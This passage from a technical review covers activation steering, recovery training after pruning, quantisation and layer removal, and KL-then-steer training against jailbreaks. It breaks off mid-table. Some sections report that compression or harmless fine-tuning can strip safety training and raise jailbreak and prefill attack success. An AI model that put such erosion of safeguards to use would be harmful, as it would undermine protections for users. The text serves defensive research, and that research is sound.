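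These studies use different scales for steering strength. A strength of 1 in the table moves an activation by the average gap between the two groups of examples, measured along the steering direction. Bas and Novak give raw multipliers. Neither study relates the size of the steer to the size of the activation, though models can need very different strengths. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, the vector that worked best for reducing toxicity had a length of 2 on Llama 3.1 8B and 35 on Gemma 2 2B.

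### Why results differ by layer, trait and model

Steering usually works best at middle layers. If it is applied early, the many layers that follow can distort it, and if it is applied late, few layers remain to work the change into fluent text. The best depth varies by model. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, it was about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen. Small changes in depth can also matter. Compassion steering on Llama worked best at layer 29, but at high strengths coherence fell sharply beyond layer 30. Bas and Novak used one layer for all 50 behaviours, which may explain some of their low scores.

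The kind of trait also matters. Steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for prompted Llama) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4), but did far worse than prompting on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, but the categories ranked differently in their strength sweep, where personas and formatting styles peaked higher than personality traits.

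Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (r = −0.045) between how well a vector worked and how far apart the examples with and without the trait lay. Herbster and colleagues did see a link, though they compared only two main traits. Compassionate and dismissive activations barely overlapped, while honest and dishonest ones did, and honesty was harder to restore. Both findings can be right, because overlap depends on the spread within each group as well as the distance between them.

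The number of examples used to build the vector also affects how much steering a model tolerates. For a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose. A likely reason is that a small sample leaves more accidental differences in the vector, and a higher strength multiplies them along with the trait.

### Adjusting the strength token by token

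Several methods reduce the damage by changing the steer rather than the weights. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) chooses a new strength at every token and layer. The method records activations from prompts that bring out the behaviour, compresses them to a few dimensions and marks out the region that holds 95% of them. It then uses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation inside that region. If no strength does, it uses the one that brings the activation closest to the region.

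The tests covered six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on three open-ended tasks. A score of 1 meant that steering had corrected every reply that lacked the behaviour. Averaged over the models, the adaptive method scored 0.55 at a perplexity of 4.7, while a fixed vector at strength 1 scored 0.32 at a perplexity of 4.3. Raising the fixed strength to 1.5 made both numbers worse, at 0.27 and 4.6, so the fixed vector could not have matched the adaptive method's score just by using a higher strength. However, some of the adaptive method's gain may come from steering more in total, because on Gemma 2 2B its average strength over all layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33, against 0.08 for the fixed vector.

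Adapting the strength doesn't by itself prevent collapse. An earlier method, MERA, increases the strength with the activation's distance from a threshold but doesn't check whether the result looks natural. On the refusal task with Llama 3.1 8B, MERA's perplexity reached 27.5, compared with 5.4 for Vogels and colleagues' method.

Another option is to steer only some tokens. Herbster and colleagues train a classifier to draw a boundary between aligned and misaligned activations, then steer only the tokens on the misaligned side. "Target" steering moves each of these tokens to a set point on the aligned side. "Mirror" steering reflects each one across the boundary, so tokens farther from the boundary move more.

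For compassion, mirror steering removed the loss of coherence, scoring 95 on both models. Its trait scores were 71 on Llama and 78 on Qwen, compared with 78 and 71 for the fixed vector. For honesty, mirror steering had the same coherence as the fixed vector but lower trait scores, at 62 compared with 75 on Llama and 54 compared with 80 on Qwen. Target steering scored 77 for honesty and 87 for coherence on Llama, and 66 and 92 on Qwen. Both selective methods used the highest strength tested for honesty, so a wider sweep might have found better settings.

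The selective methods preserved more general ability than the fixed vector, at least when the boundary was in the right place. Llama scored 82.2 on MMLU without steering. With mirror steering it scored 78.9 for honesty and 82.1 for compassion, while the fixed vector lowered the score by about 13 and 7 points. Target steering for honesty lowered it by 16 points, more than the fixed vector did, because Llama's activations on neutral text tend to fall on the dishonest side of the boundary or close to it. The method therefore changed tokens that didn't need correcting.

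Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the sharp boundary with a gradual one. At each layer, a classifier estimates, from 0 to 1, how much a token resembles undesired text, and they scale whatever steer is in use by that estimate. They report a better tradeoff between reducing toxicity and preserving performance than when the same steers are applied everywhere.

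A cruder approach is to generate several steered continuations and keep the best. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) used it for an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B writes an endless sea story that moves between calm and storm. At each step the model wrote one passage for each of eight settings, and a probe (a simple model trained to read storminess from activations) picked the passage closest to the target. The correlation between storminess and the target was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for a single steered passage and 0.36 for prompting. A judge found 58% of the selected passages degenerate, compared with 65% for single steered passages, 44% for prompting and 50% with no steering. The same probe chose and scored the passages, but the artist's ratings also favoured the selected passages over prompted ones, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.29.

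Wei and colleagues also tried rejecting candidates that a second probe flagged as degenerate. This cut the share of degenerate passages by a factor of two to three in runs with the longest context, but the correlation with the target fell from 0.96 to 0.79 in one set of runs. They then tried steering constantly away from degenerate text with a vector made for the purpose. When the preceding text was already degenerate, this did no better than doing nothing, so adding a direction may not be enough to produce good prose.

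### Restoring length, skipping tokens and steering only the prompt

Another repair scales the steered activation back to its original length:

h″ = h′ · ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖

Each layer normalises the residual stream before using it, so the next layer gets almost the same input whether the stream is longer or shorter. However, what later layers add to the stream has a larger effect when the stream is shorter. This could help those layers restore fluency, but also dilute the steer.

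*A Coin Flip Per Token* tests this rescaling only together with two other safeguards, a cap on the activation along the steering direction and a penalty on repeated tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, steered away from toxicity, the three together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. The paper attributes none of this to weaker steering, because the steer is the same in both conditions. But the cap and the rescaling both change the steered activation, and this test has no separate toxicity score, so weaker steering could explain some of the improvement. In the earlier toy example, rescaling (2, 5) to the length of (2, 1) gives about (0.8, 2.1), which removes most of the increase in the trait.

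The main proposal in *A Coin Flip Per Token* is to add the steering vector at each token with probability p and otherwise leave the activation unchanged. The vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For emotions, steering 70% of tokens kept over 75% of the effect.

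On Gemma, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered, so skipping some tokens improves fluency. Steering every token more gently would also improve fluency. Because these comparisons kept the steering strength fixed, they don't show that random skipping gives better fluency at the same level of the trait. The best strength tended to be higher when fewer tokens were steered, which suggests that steering fewer tokens and steering more gently are partly interchangeable.

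*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector to a few tokens of the prompt and none of the reply. The steer affects the reply only because the model attends to the prompt as it generates. The method also trains the vector instead of computing it from averages. Earlier trained vectors needed a separate search for the right strength, which meant generating hundreds of replies for each vector. Bao and colleagues train the strength as well, and set its learning rate in inverse proportion to the vector's so that both keep learning and training stays stable.

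They report that the prompt-only vector beats vectors applied to the whole text on AxBench, but a higher combined score doesn't show that both the trait and the fluency improved. Herbster and colleagues' results support the idea that the prompt matters. Llama's honesty score was 38 when they steered only its reply and 75 when they also steered the prompt. However, their prompts included an instruction to deceive, and steering may have directly weakened that instruction.

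### How much damage these methods leave

On the two larger models, mirror steering for compassion already produces text as coherent as a good prompt does, so fine-tuning has almost no coherence to recover. The steered trait score is still lower than the prompt's, by 10 points on Llama and 5 on Qwen, and fine-tuning would have to close that gap without reducing coherence. Fine-tuning has more room to improve honesty steering, where the best trait scores were 77 on Llama and 80 on Qwen, compared with 93 and 94 for a good prompt. At those best scores, coherence was 8 points below the prompt's on Llama and 2 points below on Qwen.

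Smaller models could benefit more from repair, but the evidence on them is more limited. Wei and colleagues' best steering method still raised the share of degenerate passages by 8 percentage points, and half of the unsteered model's passages were already degenerate. Most of the other tests on small models used perplexity, which doesn't measure how much of the text is still readable.

All of these methods also leave the later layers unchanged. They can choose a better strength, steer fewer tokens or keep activations close to those the model normally produces, but they can't make the model fluent at a strength where it now writes nonsense. Fine-tuning could in principle do that, because it changes the layers that process the steered activations. A fair test would therefore include those strengths and compare the fine-tuned model with both a fixed vector and the best adaptive steering method.

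## Recovery training in model compression: pruning, lottery tickets and quantisation

Model compression is a precedent for trying to repair a steered model with fine-tuning. To save memory and computing time, engineers prune a network, which removes some of its weights, or quantise it, which stores the weights with fewer digits. Both can make the output worse, but further training usually restores much of the lost quality.

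### Prune, mask, retrain

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) set out the modern pruning recipe in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained an image classifier normally, removed every connection whose weight was close to zero, then trained the remaining weights from their existing values at a lower learning rate.

During this last step, the network runs on the element-wise product w ⊙ m instead of on the weights w. The mask m has a 1 for each surviving weight and a 0 for each removed one, so the removed connections contribute nothing, no matter how training changes w.

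Retraining a pruned network can correct its output on common inputs while introducing errors on rare ones. Suppose a unit computes 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, and x₂ equals x₁ on nearly all inputs. Pruning removes the smaller weight and leaves 3x₁, so the input (2, 2) gives 6 instead of 7. Retraining raises the remaining weight to about 3.5, which brings the output back to about 7. On a rare input such as (2, 0), the original and pruned units both give 6, but the retrained unit gives about 7.

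Han and colleagues cut AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without raising its error rate, which was 42.78% before and 42.77% after. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall once they had removed about two-thirds of the connections, but with several rounds of pruning and retraining it held until they had removed about nine-tenths. Retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

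### Lottery tickets and rewinding

Retraining might work because the surviving weights still hold most of what the network learned, or because the surviving connections are a good set to train, whatever their current values. Frankle and Carbin (2018) tested the second idea in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by discarding the learned values. They trained a randomly initialised network, pruned the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and then trained this smaller network.

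Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that can match its accuracy when trained alone from the same starting values, in at most the same number of steps. They call this smaller network a winning ticket. On small image classifiers, they found winning tickets with less than 10 to 20% of the original weights.

The control kept the winning ticket's connections but used new random starting values. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the winning ticket matched the full network until only about 3% of the weights remained, while the control fell behind at 21%. The starting values therefore matter as well as the connections. The experiments covered only small image tasks, and on the deeper networks the method needed a lower learning rate or one that rose gradually at the start.

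Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) moved to larger image classifiers and a translation model in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*. They compared three ways to retrain the survivors:

- Fine-tuning continues from the final weights at the final, low learning rate.
- Weight rewinding resets the weights to their values from earlier in training and repeats the rest of the original schedule.
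- Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights but repeats the later part of the schedule, including its higher learning rates.

Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time. Learning-rate rewinding was best or tied for best throughout. Repeated rounds of pruning and learning-rate rewinding compressed ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million weights, about sixfold with no loss of accuracy.

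Weight rewinding came close to the best results even though it undoes most of the original training. Renda and colleagues conclude that the mask is a valuable product of pruning, so recovery comes partly from picking good connections. Learning-rate rewinding and fine-tuning start from identical weights and masks, so the difference in their results must come from the learning rate, though the experiments don't show why higher rates help.

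The mask comes from a network trained on the task that retraining is meant to recover, so it tends to keep the connections that the task needs. A steering vector lacks this advantage because it comes from the difference between examples with and without a trait, which does nothing to make the steered network easy to train. The finding on learning rates might carry over, since very small updates could repair too little of the damage. But larger updates could also cancel more of the steer.

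### Training through a rounding rule

Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it. In *LLM-QAT*, Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023) round a number x to N bits with

x̂ = s · round(x/s), where s = max|x| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, the step s is 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 is rounded to 0.3. Liu and colleagues also round the activations, so their model has altered activations during both training and use, as a steered model does when the steering vector stays on throughout.

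Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights in every forward pass, so the loss reflects the damage from rounding. But rounding also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent never moves the weights. For example, changing a weight from 0.34 to 0.341 does not change the loss, because both values round to 0.3.

The usual solution is the straight-through gradient. The training program keeps a full-precision copy of each weight and computes gradients as if rounding had a slope of one. Suppose a larger weight would lower the loss, and each update adds 0.002 to a copy that starts at 0.34. After ten updates the copy reaches 0.36, which rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the model changes. A steering vector needs no such approximation, because the slope of h + αv with respect to h is exactly one.

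Training also needs a target. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, and here the teacher is the same model before rounding. Liu and colleagues also used the original model to generate the training text. They started each text with a random token, took the most likely token for the next few steps, and sampled the rest. About 100,000 of these texts were enough, and the training ran on one machine with eight GPUs.

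They tested the result on LLaMA models with 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a 4-bit attention cache. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2 on common-sense tests before rounding. After rounding, it averaged 43.2 with the best training-free method and 60.7 with training. The 30-billion-parameter model's average fell from 71.4 to 42.5 and recovered to 69.9 with training. When the activations were rounded to 4 bits instead of 8, training could not repair the damage, and the smaller model's best average was 49.2.

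With 6-bit activations, training on the model's own text gave an average of 63.1, compared with 61.5 for web text and about 58 for Wikipedia. Yet training on Wikipedia roughly halved perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 10.7 for the original model to between 5.2 and 5.5. Judged by that perplexity alone, the models trained on Wikipedia would have seemed better than the original and the other recovered models, even though they had the lowest averages of the recovered models.

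### Equal loss, different model

Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*. They rounded a 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron model to NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. They then trained one copy with ordinary next-token prediction and another by distillation from the 16-bit original, using about 0.3 billion tokens for each.

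| Model | Loss on held-out text | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 0.408 | 0 |
| 4-bit, ordinary training | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| 4-bit, distillation | 0.416 | 0.004 |

The model with ordinary training had recovered completely by the measure of loss, but the KL divergence shows that it had become a different model that predicted the text equally well. Xin and colleagues describe such training as effectively an extra stage of post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

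The difference mattered most for models that owed their skills to reinforcement learning. AceReason Nemotron 7B scored 63.5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 58.7 after rounding. Distillation then raised the score to 62.0, but ordinary training lowered it to 46.1. The training text came from an earlier stage of the model's development, and ordinary training pulled the model back towards that stage. Recovery training can therefore erase a behaviour that was added later, so it might also erase a steer.

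Distillation was much less sensitive to the choice of training text. Training AceReason on code alone restored its mathematics scores as well as training on both code and mathematics did. Even training on random tokens kept scores on three tests within about a point of those of the model that was rounded but not retrained. The teacher supplies a full set of probabilities at every position, so the student learns how the teacher responds to the text rather than what the text contains. Each model in the study needed between 0.3 billion and 6 billion tokens, far fewer than its original training used.

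### Healing after layer removal

Rounding changes every activation slightly, but removing whole layers changes the residual stream much more, because it no longer includes what those layers would have added. The next layer then receives activations unlike those it received in training, as it does under a strong steer.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for the block of layers whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as its input. They removed that block, connected the layers on either side, and "healed" the model with LoRA training on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Each experiment fitted on a single GPU.

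The Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU until 45 to 55% of their layers were removed, when it dropped to the level of guessing. Healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly. It did far more for next-token loss, which returned almost to its original level and then rose slowly and smoothly as more layers were removed, even at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. In Llama 2 70B, scores on grade-school mathematics problems fell however few layers were removed. A healed model can therefore predict ordinary text nearly as well as before and still have lost abilities whose absence barely affects the loss.

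Gromov and colleagues also removed the deepest layers except the last, without selecting them carefully. Before healing, this did much worse than their careful selection, but after healing it did about equally well. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and doesn't teach the model anything new. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) supports this for small cuts. With 25% of layers removed, even a random choice of layers was competitive after healing. With 50% removed, the best selection method scored 42.2 on a normalised scale, selection by similarity 31.2 and random selection 20.5. Training seems to repair a small mismatch easily wherever it lies, but not a large one.

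### Recovery results from 2026

Later work on layer removal focuses on tasks that require written answers, because removing layers reduces performance on them far more than on multiple-choice tasks. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the layers from several models and fine-tuned them on answers written by the unpruned versions. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 91% of its original performance on classification tasks, but only 63% on tasks that require written answers.

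Shrestha and colleagues then made the task as easy as they could by training all the weights on answers to grade-school mathematics problems and testing on problems of the same kind. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below its original 79.3%. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with its original 46.1%. Much more training may not close the gap. A Llama model that lost half its layers and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens reached only about half its original mathematics score, although they treat this case as only suggestive because its pruning and training differed from theirs.

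Part of the loss was unrelated to fluency. Removing single layers from the middle of Llama made the model get simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 wrong on the first token of the answer, before any rambling could start. At some layers of Llama and Qwen, removal left the text largely intact but sharply reduced scores in mathematics and code. With one layer of Mistral removed, by contrast, the model gave a valid answer and then rambled. Fluency and ability can fail separately, so a repair may restore one without the other.

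Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had more success with written answers in *ShortOPD*. They removed 9 of the 36 layers of Qwen3 4B, about 25% of its parameters, after which 84% of its replies to a set of test prompts ended in a loop. They then used on-policy distillation, where the damaged model writes the text and the original model supplies the target probabilities at every token. This trains the damaged model on the situations its own mistakes lead to, which a fixed dataset would seldom contain.

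Looping text was nearly useless for this training. The original model also predicts that a loop will continue, so the two models' predictions nearly match and the loss is close to zero. The disagreement was about 35 times lower on repeated tokens than on ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the training samples short while loops were common and lengthened them as the model recovered. This took 8.5 hours, while training on long samples throughout took 35.9 hours, and the final scores differed by less than two points. A steered model that loops would pose the same problem, because an unsteered teacher would also predict that the loop continues.

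The table compares the size of the damage with what training recovered. AIME and GSM8K scores are percentages of correct answers, and the score for Qwen3 is an average over mathematics, code and open-ended tasks.

| Model and change | Recovery training | Original | Damaged | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 49B, 4-bit (AIME 2025) | Distillation, 0.3 billion tokens | 46.0 | 32.3 | 45.6 |
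| AceReason 7B, 4-bit (AIME 2025) | Distillation, 0.8 billion tokens | 63.5 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25% of layers removed (GSM8K) | Full fine-tuning on the original's answers | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, 25% of parameters removed (average) | On-policy distillation, 8.5 hours | 75.2 | roughly 6 | roughly 50 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that layer removal leaves good answers "demoted, not erased". With 4 layers removed, Qwen3 solved 49% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt and 91% within 64 attempts. The original model solved 88% in a single attempt, which is a much harder test. On more difficult mathematics, the damaged model solved only 59% within 64 attempts, against 89% for the original in one, so some ability was missing or at least very hard to elicit. The same check would be useful for steering, because if a heavily steered model produces even one fluent reply with the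 trait in 64 attempts, training has existing behaviour to reinforce.

The choice of prompts mattered more here than it did for Xin and colleagues. Leaving out mathematics or code prompts sharply reduced recovery in the omitted subject. The size of the damage may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models and methods. A quantised model keeps all its layers and needs small corrections throughout, while a model that has lost a quarter of its layers has to relearn particular skills.

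Extra trainable capacity can also help recovery. In *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact*, Oh, Lee and Ryu (2026) made the trainable additions larger during recovery, then merged them into an equivalent compact form. This raised reasoning scores over strong alternatives by up to 5.5 points at 25% pruning and 8.4 points at 50%, with no extra overhead when the model runs.

### What average scores hide

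Early work on pruned image classifiers showed that good average accuracy can hide losses in specific classes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of compression and tested each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes separately. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall average.

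| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 16-bit quantisation | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit quantisation, fixed-point | 76.5% | 119 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |

The 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the 58 flagged after 16-bit quantisation are little evidence of a real effect. At 70% pruning, 372 classes were flagged, far more than chance would explain, although overall accuracy had fallen by less than two points. More classes gained relative to the average than lost, but the losses were larger.

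Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed. Even the unpruned network classified only about 40% of these correctly. People judged the given label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the disagreement therefore involved poor labels, but much of it involved fine distinctions and unusual cases, like the rare input that retraining spoiled in the example above.

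Damage to language models is similarly uneven. *ReCal* (2026) measures it as the KL divergence between the original and pruned models at each token. The worst-affected fifth of tokens accounted for about 82% of the total. For those tokens, the average divergence fell from 2.11 to 0.71 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.63 after on-policy distillation. In a steered model, many of the most divergent tokens would be those that express the trait, so distillation towards the unsteered model would correct them most strongly.

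Compression can also weaken behaviours that developers deliberately trained into a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study by Kharinaev and colleagues, who found that quantisation could remove a model's safety training while perplexity stayed low. It also cites a study in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that researchers had trained them to forget.

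*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded more often after quantisation or after random noise was added to its weights or activations, and that more noise did more harm. When a steered model refuses fewer harmful requests, the cause may therefore be the size of the disturbance as much as the direction of the vector. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

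Recovery training can do further harm, even when the text is harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics problems, sentiment labels or code made attacks on them more successful. The recovery studies described above mostly tested mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. Their good averages are therefore weak evidence that refusals or a particular style survived, and a steered trait is more like a style than a mathematical skill.

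*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) comes closest to the problem of cancellation, because it tests whether training restores a concept that was deliberately removed. Lo, Cohen and Barez trained small language models to label names in text, ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the labelling score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

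The concept partly reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had previously responded to something similar. Retraining therefore restored the behaviour by another route after the usual one was damaged. However, the retraining data required the model to label place names, which directly rewarded the concept's return. Training on text unrelated to a steered trait would push less hard against the steer. In another of the models, DistilGPT2, the place-name neurons were also less important than their ranking suggests, since removing random neurons did more damage.

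### Where the analogy with steering breaks down

Recovery training in compression aims to offset the change. In the pruning example, the weight rose from 3 to 3.5 to make up for the missing 0.5, and the closer the output came to the original, the better the recovery. This training doesn't reduce the memory saving, because the mask holds the removed weights at zero however the other weights change.

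A steering vector can stay active throughout training, just as a pruning mask or rounding rule does. But the vector is meant to change the output, so weights that restore the original output undo the steer, even though the vector is still added at every token.

| | Pruning | Quantisation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force during training | Mask | Rounding rule | Added vector |
| Purpose of the change | Smaller model | Smaller model | Different behaviour |
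| Ideal output after recovery | The original model's | The original model's | Fluent text with the trait |
| Can the other weights defeat the purpose? | No | No | Yes |

The best recovery methods in compression therefore risk undoing the steer. They use the original model as the teacher, often on text it wrote, and in the earlier toy example this kind of target cancelled the steer. Gromov and colleagues suggest improving healing with an extra loss that pulls the activations at the cut back to their original values. With a steering vector on, the same loss would train the model to subtract the vector.

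A teacher for a steered model has to show the trait as well as write fluently. The unsteered model could do both if prompted to show the trait. But the student might then learn the trait directly from the teacher, so testing it with the vector off would be essential.

Cancelling a steer may also be much easier than recovering from compression. A removed layer's contribution varies with the input, and Shrestha and colleagues could not fully replace it even by training all the remaining weights. A fixed steer adds the same vector for every input, so cancelling it takes only 4,096 constants in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The losses that remain after a pruned model is retrained are therefore no reason to expect part of a steer to survive training.

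This difference in difficulty could also affect how much of the model to train. If learning to write well from unusual activations takes capacity, as relearning skills lost to pruning does, then a very small LoRA might be able to cancel the steering vector but not repair the text. Experiments with several LoRA sizes could test this.

Healing gives some grounds for optimism, because it shows that modest training on a few hundred million tokens with one GPU can make a language model predict text well again after an abrupt change to its residual stream. The removed layers stay removed, so the remaining ones must have adapted. But we can't tell from next-token loss whether they learned to work with the altered stream or to restore what was missing from it. Compression researchers rarely need to know, since either outcome works for them.

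In steering, the closest equivalent to a pruning mask is removing a direction by projection. If training reapplied the projection after every update, the affected layers could not write along that direction again, just as a pruned weight cannot return. But the behaviour could still come back along other directions, as place names did in other neurons. A constraint on weights or activations protects a behavioural change only to the extent that the behaviour depends on what the constraint holds fixed.

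## Training with the vector on, using harmless text

The best recovery methods in compression train the damaged model to match the original. In 2024, Stickland and colleagues applied this idea to a steered model and called the method KL-then-steer. They planned to add a vector for caution only when a classifier flagged a request as suspicious. The classifier would sometimes flag harmless requests, so they wanted the model to answer those well even with the vector on.

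### The loss and the algorithm

During training, two models read the same ordinary conversation. One is the original Llama 2 7B Chat, which has no vector and never changes. The other starts as a copy of it, has a steering vector v added, and learns to reduce

L = average over v and x of D(P_v(·|x) ‖ P₀(·|x))

Here x is the text so far, P_v is the steered model's next-token distribution and P₀ is the original's.

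The steered distribution comes first in the KL divergence, so the loss heavily penalizes tokens that are likely only under the steered model. If the steer raises one token's probability from 0.01% to 10% and scales the others down in proportion, the loss is about 0.60. With the two distributions swapped, it would be about 0.10. The heavy penalty is useful if the token is gibberish, but it is just as large if the token is a word that expresses the trait.

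Each training step works like this:

1. With a probability of 12.5%, leave the vector out and skip to step 5.
2. Pick a "bad" concept at random, such as crime or anger, and draw 5 to 10 sentences about it. Pair each one with a sentence about a benign concept, such as tennis or science.
3. Take the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the vector.
4. Multiply it by a random strength between −c and c, so that it points each way equally often.
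5. Compute the loss on a batch of ordinary requests and update a rank-128 LoRA.

Training on 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, took about 12 hours on one GPU. In early tests, this loss worked better than fine-tuning on the original model's written answers. When tested without the vector, the model trained on both steered and unsteered batches scored 6.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.44 when every training batch was steered. Training on a wider range of concepts gave 6.49, so Stickland and colleagues kept the narrower set, whose vectors had got the model to comply with harmful requests in early tests.

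In the earlier toy model, a layer could cancel the vector (0, 4) by always writing (0, −4). If the sign is random, so that the vector is sometimes (0, 4) and sometimes (0, −4), no constant can offset it. The model would have to become less sensitive to the second coordinate, or estimate the vector from its activations and subtract that estimate. Ignoring the coordinate would also make the model worse at reading ordinary text, which may discourage complete cancellation.

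It also makes cancellation harder to detect. If a model has learned to subtract a fixed vector, its behavior shifts in the opposite direction when the vector is turned off. A model that has learned to ignore a direction behaves normally without the vector, so KL-then-steer has to be judged mainly with the vector on.

### Results on harmful requests

Stickland and colleagues tested the model with a vector for caution made from different data, good and bad replies to harmful requests. Negative strengths make the model more cautious. They measured how often two kinds of attack succeeded. The jailbreak test puts harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts, and the prefill test supplies the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. They used MT-Bench to measure the quality of replies to ordinary requests.

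| Strength | Model | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| 0 | Trained | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| −0.25 | Original | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| −0.5 | Original | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| −0.5 | Trained | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| −0.75 | Original | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| −0.75 | Trained | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At −0.75, the MT-Bench score is 0.50 points higher after training, and both attack rates are unchanged. This is the clearest sign of repair, but steering had lowered the original model's score by 1.86 points, so training seems to have repaired only about a quarter of the damage. At −0.5, where the damage was milder, training seems to have repaired most of it, recovering 0.38 of the 0.48 points lost.

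When the models are compared at equal attack rates instead of equal strengths, the size of the repair depends on the test. On the jailbreak test, the trained model at −0.5 matches the original at −0.75 and scores 6.43 on MT-Bench instead of 4.67, which would be a large repair. On the prefill test, the trained model at −0.5 matches the original at −0.25, which scores 6.24, so the gain is only 0.19. About half of that gain could come from the extra training alone, since the trained model also scores 0.10 higher with no vector. A copy trained on the same text without vectors would have shown how much the extra training contributed, but the study has no such control.

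The attack rates are also too noisy to show small changes in the steer. The prefill test has only 50 requests, so the difference between 86% and 88% is one request. The jailbreak test has roughly 900 to 1,800 prompts, judging by the description of its categories, so chance can move a rate of 20% by about a point. The vector lowers that rate by less than three points at any strength in the table. If training had cancelled a third of the steer, this test probably wouldn't have detected it.

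The judge for the jailbreak test had instructions to treat nonsense as harmless, so a steer that breaks the text can make the model look safer. Some of the original model's apparent caution at −0.75 may have been nonsense that the judge scored as harmless.

MT-Bench scores also fall when a model refuses reasonable requests. Stickland and colleagues saw this when they used a cautious system prompt instead of a vector. The score dropped as low as 3.54, and they found from the replies that the model was refusing too many harmless requests. If the vector has a similar effect, part of the recovered score comes from the model becoming less cautious on ordinary requests. That change suits their purpose, but it cancels the steer on those requests rather than repairing fluency.

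In their NeurIPS workshop abstract, Stickland and colleagues give a much larger number, writing that their best method "prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks". That method combines KL-then-steer with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. In their main results, the combination lowered jailbreak success from 20.3% to 13.5%, a fall of one third, and scored 6.30 on MT-Bench. Most of the fall came from preference training, which reached 14.3% without steering. Preference training with the same weak steer, but without KL-then-steer, gave 13.4% and an MT-Bench score of 6.17, so KL-then-steer added about 0.13 points on MT-Bench and did not lower jailbreak success further.

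A simpler way to protect ordinary requests is to steer only those that a separate safety classifier flags. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of the MT-Bench requests, so the original model kept its full score of 6.53. Stickland and colleagues consider this comparable to their trained model without a classifier. But the classifier missed about 30% of the prompts in the jailbreak test, so jailbreaks still succeeded 20.0% of the time, barely below the unsteered rate.

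### The same model with a vector against sycophancy

A second experiment used the same trained model with a different vector, one meant to reduce sycophancy. The test uses multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, in which the user claims to prefer a randomly chosen answer. The vector came from contrasting correct replies with replies that followed the user on 40 other questions.

| Strength | Model | Followed the user | Correct | MT-Bench |
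|---|---|---|---|---|
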